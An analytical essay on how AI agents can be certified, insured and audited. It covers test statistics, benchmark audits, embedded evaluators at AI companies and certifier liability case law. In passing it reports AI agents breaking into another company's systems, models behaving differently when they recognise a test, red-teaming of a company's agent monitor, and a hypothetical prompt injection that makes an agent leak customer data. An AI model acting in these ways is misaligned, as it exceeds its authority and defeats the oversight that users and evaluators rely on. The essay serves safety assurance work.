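A certifier can use all three kinds of evidence, but different organisations hold them. Insurers have records only of the losses their customers claimed for. To learn from these records, an insurer has to know which product and version each customer was running. Anyone with access to an agent can test it, provided the vendor supplies the version that customers use. Inspecting the developer means examining its internal models, training records and decisions, and talking to its staff. The developer holds almost all of this material and usually decides who sees it.

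### How many claims would an insurer need?

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether the retailer's filter reduces the share of customers who make a claim each year from 2% to 1.5%. It gives the filter to a random half of its customers and compares the two halves. Claims vary by chance, so the groups must be large enough to give the insurer an 80% probability of detecting a real difference of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The insurer also accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The number of policy-years it needs in each group is then roughly

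n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the claim frequency without the filter (0.02) and p₂ is the frequency with it (0.015). The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% probability. The answer is about 10,800 policy-years in each group, during which the insurer would expect 216 claims without the filter and 162 with it. An insurer with 1,000 retailers would have 500 in each group, so it would need almost 22 years.

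Larger effects take much less data to detect. If the filter halved the frequency to 1%, about 2,300 policy-years per group would be enough. An insurer might therefore learn fairly soon that a very good filter works, but take far longer to find out which of two good filters is better.

The filter's effect on rare harms is much harder to measure. If claims were a hundred times less frequent and the filter still prevented a quarter of them, the insurer would need about 1.1 million policy-years in each group. With severe harms, one claim can outweigh all the others. A group with 200 claims of $200,000 each costs the insurer $40 million, and a single $50 million claim would more than double that. A comparison of total costs could then depend on which group happened to include that claim.

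A new kind of harm produces no claims until somebody suffers it, and an insurer that excludes it from its policies won't collect claims data on it even then. The formula also assumes that customers' losses are independent. If one faulty update hits 500 retailers on the same day, the 500 claims give the insurer data on only one event.

At-Bay has gathered more than 100,000 policy-years of data, so a cyber insurer can collect enough data on ordinary losses. As of November 2026, no insurer appears to have published a comparable record for AI agents. Munich Re presumably has some useful private records from aiSure, but a model that misses its promised accuracy is a different kind of loss from an agent that issues fraudulent refunds.

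There is more information about incidents than about claims. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if a court accepts that number, an insurer could not set a price from it without knowing how many agents were running and for how long, what each incident cost, and whether OpenAI's internal agents behave like the ones its customers use.

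*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events, meaning harms that occur after companies release AI products. Such a system could record uninsured incidents. It would be much more useful to insurers if companies also reported how many conversations their agents handled, because ten fraudulent refunds in 1,000 conversations indicate a worse agent than ten in a million.

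### What can 5,000 tests rule out?

Tests are attractive because they provide data before anyone loses money. Suppose AIUC runs 5,000 simulated attacks on the retailer's agent and none succeeds. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*) to the power of 5,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.06%. AIUC can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.06%, which still allows about 600 failures in a million conversations of the kind tested.

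Dividing three by the number of tests is a quick way to get the same result. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, AIUC would need about three million tests with no failures.

The limit is also weaker for any single risk. If AIUC divided ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests equally among the 14 risk categories, each category got about 417. If the system had no failures in those 417 tests, its failure rate in that category could still be as high as about 0.7%. A buyer can't calculate even this limit for ElevenLabs without knowing how many attacks succeeded.

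All these figures hold only if the tests are independent. A tester can easily produce 5,000 attacks by rewording 50 basic ideas 100 times each. If the agent resists one version of an idea, it will probably resist most of the others. In the extreme case, where all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 50 trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%.

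The tests must also represent what the agent will face, and attackers make this almost impossible. Suppose the agent falls for one in every 10,000 attacks that a tester might try. If the tester picks 5,000 attacks at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them will succeed. But an attacker who finds wording that works will send the same message a thousand times, and perhaps sell it to others. Against that attacker, the agent's failure rate is close to 100%, not 0.01%.

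If the vendor then replaces the model inside the agent, the 5,000 results come from a product the retailer no longer has. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research notes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Tests are therefore better at proving that a product has a weakness than that it has none. In October 2026, METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. This is one of the few public examples of outsiders testing a safety tool inside a leading AI company. Each vulnerability is solid evidence of a weakness that OpenAI can fix, but the list does not show how many more they would have found in another three weeks.

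### Who checks the test?

A certifier could run enough tests and still reach the wrong verdict because the tests were faulty. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. When the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it says it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

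The best-known recent example concerns coding ability, not safety. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real software. A model writes a solution to each task, and automated checks test whether it is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had checks that rejected correct solutions.

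The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models were failing. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of the full set would be faulty, so a model that solved every task correctly could have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which can raise scores. A difference of a few percentage points between two models could therefore reflect faulty checks or memorization rather than skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. A certifier that switched to different tasks would have to check those too, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Pro in July 2026.

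A safety certifier should conduct an audit like OpenAI's in February, but look at different cases. OpenAI examined tasks that models failed, so it was likely to find checks that were too strict. In a safety test, the more dangerous error is a check that is too lenient and records a successful attack as blocked. To find these errors, an auditor has to examine the tests the agent passed, which usually attract less attention because the vendor has no reason to dispute them.

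This need not be very expensive. If reviewers read a random 200 of the agent's 5,000 results and disagreed with 10 of the verdicts, they could estimate that about 2% to 9% of all the verdicts were wrong. They would still have to judge separately whether the attacks were realistic, since even perfect grading doesn't show how the system handles attacks that weren't tested, such as those using e-mail attachments.

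Outsiders are also starting to examine developers' private tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, due to start in early December 2026. Transluce plans to assess the scope and quality of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. This is close to certifying the tests, although Transluce will write a report rather than issue a certificate.

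### The four AI Assurance Levels

A certifier needs access to a developer's internal information to answer some questions. For example, an outside test can't show whether the company published its ten best results and withheld the rest, or whether it uses a more dangerous model internally than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence people should place in an audit.

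| Level | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with some access to the models' inner workings, samples of logs, safety documents and interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
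| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions, and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, logs that reveal tampering, checks on the computer hardware, and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the system's designers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

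The level measures how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusion. An AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a buyer who sees the level in an advertisement still needs to read the conclusion to learn whether the company is safe.

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That testing would reveal little about the rest of the company. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model being examined is the one customers receive. These checks could expose careless work or selective reporting. An audit at either level would probably miss deliberate deception by the company, such as hiding an entire training run.

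Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year.

Few vendors of customer-service agents could afford this. Many also build their agents on a larger company's model and can't open that company's files to an auditor. A certifier of the retailer's agent would have to rely on what others had learned about the underlying model. If nobody had inspected it, the certifier would have only its own tests.

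### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, most outside evaluators worked with early versions of a model or with documents. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in early 2026, METR received the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can find weak arguments in such material, but mostly sees what the developer chose to write down.

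In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The two companies' arrangements have since differed considerably.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving the outside evaluator METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This is the highest of three planned tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

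OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares four of the arrangements with the clearest terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
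| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | A narrow question | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may withhold information and selects the staff they can speak to | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
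| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may request redactions and nothing about internal-only models may appear |

OpenAI's pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce states plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR's project covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that a company with so much control over the people and questions involved could not call the result independent. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

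The most useful criticism for a certifier is thezvi's observation that none of the four projects mainly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. All four might produce good research on how models behave without verifying any of the company's public promises. However, OpenAI calls these projects a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

METR's access at Anthropic seems closest to Brundage and colleagues' AAL-2. METR has access to internal systems and staff, but not to everything it might consider relevant, which AAL-3 would require. Transluce's pilot has some features of AAL-2, such as access to safety documents, but is much shorter than the months AAL-2 calls for.

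An evaluator can have close access to a company without being independent of it. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with. Transluce will not accept payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but it will use computing power that OpenAI pays for. Transluce has a better claim to independence than Accenture, but OpenAI has restricted its access.

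### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator who learns a lot about an AI system may not be able to share the findings. The information that best explains a risk is often commercially valuable. For example, a method that makes a model improve quickly interests competitors as much as safety researchers.

METR faced this problem in a separate assessment of Anthropic that began before the embedded programme. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, it examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Some of its evidence concerned unreleased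 models, which outsiders could not have tested.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't see most of the reasoning. In its March review of a different Anthropic report, METR (2026) had counted only five redactions and thought that publishing the missing passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding.

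Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would show others how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, even if the redactions also suit Anthropic's business.

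METR published conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. It judged that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These disagreements are some evidence that METR could speak freely. A stronger check would be to let a second evaluator see the same unredacted evidence and publish its own conclusion, as with the back-checks in Gujarat.

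Evaluators can also withhold criticism even when a company redacts nothing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, METR admitted that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions, and in some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. METR's candour is unusual, and less candid evaluators probably face the same pressure.

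Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that might embarrass it. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration.

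Developers also want time to act before the public learns of a problem. OpenAI included this among seven principles for assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a security flaw. If an evaluator found wording that defeated the retailer's filter, publishing it immediately would help attackers more than customers. A fixed deadline would stop the vendor from keeping the flaw quiet indefinitely. There is less reason to delay publishing a finding that the company had broken its own rules, since this would not usually help an attacker.

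Better safeguards could make developers more willing to share data. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a few of its staff may see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on monitored devices or on the company's premises, with contractual penalties for leaks. They also want test environments that prevent the developer from watching the tests, so that it can't train its next model to pass them. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried software that protects both sides, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

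### Time to read the evidence, and lawyers who withhold it

Access to data is of limited use if the evaluator lacks the time to examine it. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI initially had two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A certifier that advertises access to a million transcripts should therefore state how many of them were read by people and how it checked the rest.

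Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, can also prevent an evaluator from seeing the most informative document about an incident. If the company's lawyers commission the investigation, the report may be privileged, and showing it to an outsider could forfeit the protection. The company then has a legal reason to refuse, even if it wants the evaluator to understand what happened. Privileged information is one of the few things METR can't see at Anthropic.

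Privilege generally covers what the client and its lawyers tell each other, not the underlying facts. If the retailer's agent issued 300 fraudulent refunds, the lawyers' opinion of who was to blame may be privileged, but the agent's log of those refunds usually is not. A certifier or insurer could require the vendor to keep such logs and to prepare a factual timeline after every serious incident, separately from any legal advice. It would have to put these requirements in the contract before any incident, while the vendor still wants the certificate or policy.

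## Who is liable when a certified AI tool fails?

The logs and timelines a vendor must keep under its contract become evidence if someone sues. Suppose the retailer's filter is certified to block instructions injected through chat messages. An attacker finds wording that gets past it, and the agent sends the attacker the names, addresses and order histories of 20,000 customers. The investigation, customer letters and lawsuits cost the retailer $3 million.

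### One leak and four companies

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that current law treats an AI system as property, which has no duties and can't be a defendant. Any claim has to be made against the people or companies that built, sold, checked or used the system.

| Company | What it may owe the retailer | What it may owe the retailer's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter vendor | Whatever the sales contract promises, often up to a cap | Possibly damages for negligence |
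| Retailer | Nothing; it bears its own losses | Whatever its privacy terms and data-protection law require |
| Certifier | Possibly damages for a careless certificate | Possibly the same, though the connection is weaker |
| Retailer's insurer | Payment under the policy | Usually nothing directly, though it may pay their claims on the retailer's behalf |

Suppose the vendor's contract caps its liability at one year's fee of $50,000, and the retailer's cyber policy pays up to $1 million after a deductible. The retailer recovers $1.05 million and is left with a loss of $1.95 million. It therefore has a good reason to consider suing the certifier, and so does the insurer, which can usually take over its customer's right to sue once it has paid a claim.

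The vendor could argue that nobody can foresee what an autonomous agent will do. Mukherjee and Chang worry that such arguments will let companies escape responsibility. The argument would be weak here because the vendor sells its product specifically to stop prompt injection. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers and users took. This is not current law, but under it a certified filter would help the retailer defend itself against customers' claims, unless the retailer had left the filter switched off.

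The retailer has no contract with the certifier, because the vendor commissioned the certificate. Lawyers call this a lack of privity, and certifiers once relied on it heavily as a defence. Two American courts rejected it in the 1960s.

### A magazine's seal on a pair of shoes

In March 1966 a Californian woman bought a pair of shoes, wore them the same day, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was badly hurt. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine that told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". The woman sued Hearst as well as the shop and the distributor. She alleged that Hearst had taken money for the advertising and the seal, and had either never examined the shoes or examined them carelessly.

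The trial court dismissed her claims against Hearst, but in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969) the California Court of Appeal revived the claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone relies on. The judges reasoned that Hearst had in effect lent its reputation to the shoes, for its own profit and to persuade people to buy them. The seal implied that Hearst had taken reasonable steps to examine the product independently and with some expertise. Hearst therefore owed buyers ordinary care in issuing the seal, even without a contract.

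A certifier today might raise defences similar to two of Hearst's. Hearst argued that its liability was limited because the promise behind the seal covered only a replacement or refund. The court replied that a limit on a contractual promise does not limit liability for an injury caused by negligence. Hearst also argued that "good ones" was only an opinion. The court answered that Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested party with superior knowledge, and that such a party may be liable for careless opinions as well as statements of fact. Marsh's description of the Cyber Catalyst designation as a "consensus view" might therefore protect the insurers less than it appears to.

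But the court was deciding only whether the woman's allegations, if true, would support a claim. It did not find that the shoes were dangerous or that Hearst had been careless. It also refused to hold Hearst liable without fault, because Hearst had at most examined samples and could not know about a defect in one particular pair. A software certifier would have trouble making that argument about identical copies of the version it tested, but could fairly make it about a later version.

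Hearst's refund clause also differed from Marsh's disclaimer, which says that a designation carries no warranty and no liability. A buyer who has read that disclaimer may find it harder to show that relying on the designation was reasonable, which the rule applied in *Hanberry* requires. One kind of limiting clause failed in *Hanberry*, but the case leaves open how a court would treat a prominent and explicit disclaimer.

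California courts have not extended the rule far. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a magazine over a product it had advertised. The court described *Hanberry* as the only reported California decision that had held a publisher liable for an advertised product.

A bigger obstacle to claims over the leaked data is that *Hanberry* concerned a physical injury. In a later California case, summarised by the law firm Severson & Werson, a buyer alleged that a certificate saying poultry came from humanely raised chickens was false. The buyer could not rely on *Hanberry* because the buyer had suffered no physical harm. Another type of claim covers information supplied for business purposes, but it is broadly limited to the people for whom the certifier intended the information. The retailer might qualify if the certifier wrote its report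 for companies choosing a filter. The 20,000 customers, who had probably never heard of the certifier, would find it much harder to qualify. If the agent had instead told a pharmacy's customers to take the wrong dose, those who fell ill could have tried the argument that worked in *Hanberry*.

### UL and an exploding fire extinguisher

In January 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at a block of flats in Virginia when a colleague's extinguisher exploded and injured him. The extinguisher's label said it had passed a test at 500 pounds of pressure and carried the words "Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc." and "Inspected". Hempstead sued the manufacturer and Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), accusing UL of negligently approving a dangerous design.

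In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), UL asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware to reject Hempstead's claim without a trial. UL had neither made nor sold the extinguisher and had no contract with Hempstead or his employer. It also argued that it did not approve designs. Judge Steel called this last argument "straining at words". UL tested products against its own standards of construction and published a list of those that passed, so listing a product amounted to approving its design.

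UL's listing also helped the manufacturer sell the extinguisher that exploded, because the county's fire code required extinguishers in blocks of flats and let the responsible official rely on the listing when choosing them.

Judge Steel found no earlier decision on the liability of a testing company. He turned to section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under this section, a company that provides a service to one party and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect others may be liable to those others for physical harm if its carelessness increases the risk. He concluded that UL would be liable if Hempstead proved at trial that UL had negligently approved the design and that this caused his injury.

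Like *Hanberry*, this decision let a case continue. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that UL had been negligent, which UL denied. UL blamed the manufacturer for joining the metal parts badly, a fault that approving a good design could not have prevented. The judge was also predicting, from a federal court in Delaware, what a Virginia court would do.

His reasoning on risk was generous to Hempstead. He said that the risk was obviously higher with UL's alleged carelessness than with a careful examination. But the extinguisher would have been equally likely to explode if UL had never examined it. The stronger argument is that without UL's listing, the official might have chosen a different extinguisher. By the same logic, a certifier of AI filters faces more liability risk if insurers, regulators or government buyers accept its certificate as sufficient, and the publisher of a benchmark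 such as BELLS-O, which buyers are free to ignore, faces less.

### An insurer's free inspections

Insurers that inspect their customers can face a claim even if they issue no certificate. On 19 March 1957, a construction hoist carrying 19 workmen fell six floors at a courthouse site in Jacksonville, Florida. Seven died and the others were severely injured. The main contractor's insurer, American Mutual, had been sending a safety engineer to the site at no charge. A jury cleared the companies that made the cable and the hoist but found the insurer liable for $1,569,400 in total.

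American Mutual argued that its engineer had made only casual observations for the company's own purposes. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope Corp* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court, applying Florida law, rejected this argument and restored the jury's award, which a lower court had overturned. The insurer's advertising was particularly damaging. The plaintiffs produced 29 advertisements that told contractors its engineers took an active part in preventing accidents. The engineer had also written to the contractor about continuing the insurer's service "in making your operations safe".

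The insurer's inspector had looked at the hoist on each visit after it began operating. But he admitted that inspecting a cable properly means cleaning off the grease, feeling along the strands and using a magnifying glass, and that he had done none of this. The contractor had added a worn pulley wheel less than 10 inches across, and experts testified that a wheel that small could wear out a cable two and a half to five times as fast as a 16-inch one. Tests after the accident found 21 feet of cable almost in pieces. The court held that a jury could reasonably call this negligence, even though the insurer had no contract with the workmen and no control over the hoist. The workmen did not have to prove that anyone had relied on the inspections.

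The court distinguished American Mutual from insurers that had looked at a business once to decide what to charge. An AI insurer that asks on its application form whether a company uses a filter is close to those insurers. One that runs test attacks on its customer's agent every quarter, sends recommendations and advertises the service as protection looks much more like American Mutual.

*Nelson* is also weaker authority than its facts suggest. The Illinois Supreme Court later noted that three judges had dissented and that the decision rested on the wording of Florida's workers' compensation law. Other states disagreed about the principle. According to Self Funding Magazine (2013), Michigan's courts treated an insurer's inspection as part of deciding whether and how to insure, not as a service to anyone else. Georgia's courts allowed an injured worker to sue if either the worker or the employer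 had relied on the inspection.

WorkCompWriter's *Illinois* (2012) recounts how legislators in several states responded to the early cases by extending employers' immunity to insurers and some safety inspectors. Under workers' compensation, injured employees receive benefits without proving fault and in return generally can't sue their employer. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court applied the extended immunity to inspectors who had failed to notice a missing guardrail, so a worker left paraplegic by a fall through the unguarded opening could not sue them.

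These statutes would not protect the insurer or certifier of the retailer's filter from lawsuits by the retailer's customers, because customers are not employees. But a legislature could grant similar immunity if it feared that liability would stop insurers from inspecting. The existing immunity was easier to defend because injured workers still received compensation, while the people whose data leaked have no equivalent fund.

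### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The longest-running test of a certifier's liability concerns breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on its implants. TÜV checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to France Bleu's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. A French regulator exposed the fraud during an inspection in March 2010. By then an estimated 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

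PIP no longer exists, so its victims turned to its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that its job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. France's criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud.

The EU's Court of Justice partly supported this defence. It ruled that certifiers need not inspect devices and may rely on the manufacturer's data, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). In its own, more careful summary, TÜV said that certifiers have no *general* obligation to examine devices or business records, or to make unannounced visits. That left room to argue about what a certifier must do after seeing a warning sign.

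In February 2021, a French appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). A court could similarly ask whether the filter's certifier should have noticed a mismatch in the records. If the filter's logs show that it checked one million messages in a month when the agent handled three million, two thirds of the messages bypassed it. An auditor could see this by comparing the two numbers, without a technical test.

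A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeals court reversed the judgment. France's highest civil court quashed that reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where TÜV lost again (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). The Paris judges limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, which excluded several hundred of about 2,500 women.

In May 2023 the highest court ruled again and sent several cases to a court in Lyon. TÜV emphasises that the court quashed all or part of the earlier judgments, while the news agency EFE reports that it confirmed the certifier's liability. One of the rulings, Cour de cassation (2023), partly quashed the earlier judgment, which leaves some room for both accounts. In that ruling, the judges found that the appeals court had contradicted itself about dates. It had blamed TÜV's failings for PIP's use of the CE mark since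 April 2001, but had also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have detected it at an audit in November 2004. A better audit in 2004 could not have protected women who already had their implants by then.

In the latest judgment, on 29 January 2026, the Toulon court awarded final compensation to 371 women, 341 of them British. EFE, citing the women's lawyer, reports that TÜV must pay each woman between €6,000 and €47,000. The total is therefore between €2.2 million and €17.4 million. French courts had previously ordered only advance payments, and the lawyer expects further decisions over the next two years.

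TÜV has mostly won elsewhere. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), German courts dismissed every claim in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. TÜV was thus held liable in one country but not in its neighbour for approving the same manufacturer under the same European rules. An AI certifier whose customers operate in several countries can't easily predict what a failure will cost it. Victims can't count on quick payment either, since the women in this case waited almost 16 years after the fraud came to light.

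### Would a careful test have found the flaw?

Besides proving that the filter's certifier was careless, the retailer would have to show that the carelessness caused its loss, normally by proving that this was more likely than not.

Suppose the filter lets through one in every 1,000 attacks of the kind that succeeded, and the certifier's standard calls for 500 random, independent attacks. A full and careful test then has a 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%, chance of finding the flaw. Even a certifier that skipped the test entirely could argue that the test would probably have found nothing. If the standard calls for 5,000 such attacks, the chance is over 99%, and a certifier that ran only 500 would find that much harder to argue. A certifier that advertises thousands of tests therefore offers buyers better protection, and they have a stronger legal case if it runs fewer.

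The retailer would then need to show what would have happened without the certifier's mistake. If the vendor would have repaired the flaw, or the retailer would have bought another filter that blocked the attack, the mistake mattered. But if every filter on the market had the same weakness, the data might have leaked anyway.

If the certifier kept logs of its test attacks and results, an expert could repeat the test on the same version of the filter. If it kept nothing, it may seem to be hiding something, but the retailer would still have to reconstruct the test, and the vendor may have replaced that version of the software months ago.

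### When the tester does the damage

A certifier may also cause a loss itself. To test whether an agent will leak data or misuse its tools, testers try to make it do so. If they use the live system by mistake, any customer records they extract will be real. An agent under test may also reach somebody else's computers. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can get into another company's systems.

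A tester that releases an attack on a real company is in a worse legal position than UL or American Mutual, which failed to notice dangers that someone else had created. In *Nelson*, the lower court sided with American Mutual because it thought an unpaid inspector should be liable only for creating a danger. Even that narrower rule would not protect the tester, because the tester created the danger itself.

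Disclaimers are also less useful against claims from companies outside the test. A vendor can agree in its contract with the tester to bear the risk of a test, but an outside company has agreed to nothing and may not know about the test. The vendor could promise to reimburse the tester for these claims, but the tester might have to cover them itself if the vendor ran out of money.

The obvious precautions are to use invented customer records, disconnect the test system from the internet and have someone ready to stop the test. A standard for AI certifiers should probably require all three before requiring more realistic attacks. However, an isolated copy of the retailer's agent may behave differently from the live one, so a certifier may miss a weakness that appears only when the agent uses its real tools.

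### Careful certifiers, vague certifiers and no certifiers

Liability can give certifiers a financial reason to test carefully. Suppose a thorough test costs a certifier $40,000 more than a superficial one and reduces the chance of a $2 million loss from 5% to 1%. The extra testing prevents $80,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. A certifier that had to pay for every failure would do it, but one that never had to pay would save $40,000 by skipping it. If victims win only 30% of the time, the thorough test reduces the certifier's expected payments by just $24,000, so skipping it is still cheaper. Claimants have had trouble with physical harm, causation and national differences, so 30% may be optimistic for a data leak.

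A certifier can also respond to the risk of lawsuits by making weaker claims, since a claim like "can be effective" is hard to prove false. If lawyers draft certificates only to avoid lawsuits, the claims may be too weak to help buyers choose.

*Hanberry* suggests that vagueness is a weak defence, since the praise in that case, "good ones", was very vague. A precise certificate can protect a certifier better. If it covers only one version of the filter and only chat messages, a customer who loses data through an e-mail attachment can't plausibly claim that the certifier approved the filter for e-mail. The certifier can also use its test records to show that any detection rate it stated was accurate.

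The threat that certifiers will leave the market is more serious. If one certificate in 200 led to a $20 million judgment, the expected cost would be $100,000 per certificate. A certifier that charges $50,000 would have to triple its fee to be as well off as before. A large company with a lot to lose might stop certifying AI tools. A small laboratory with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is at most $25,000 per certificate, and it might continue. Heavy liability could therefore drive out the certifiers most able to compensate victims.

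Requiring every certifier to carry insurance against its own mistakes would reduce this problem. The insurer would also have a reason to check how the certifier tests tools. Premiums would raise the cost of certificates, though, and an insurer may be unwilling to cover a kind of work with so little history.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith. They want it to apply only to auditors that follow established best practices, and they want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable. For the filter, a legislature might protect a certifier that ran the full published test, kept its records and followed up on inconsistencies, but not one that issued the certificate without running the test.

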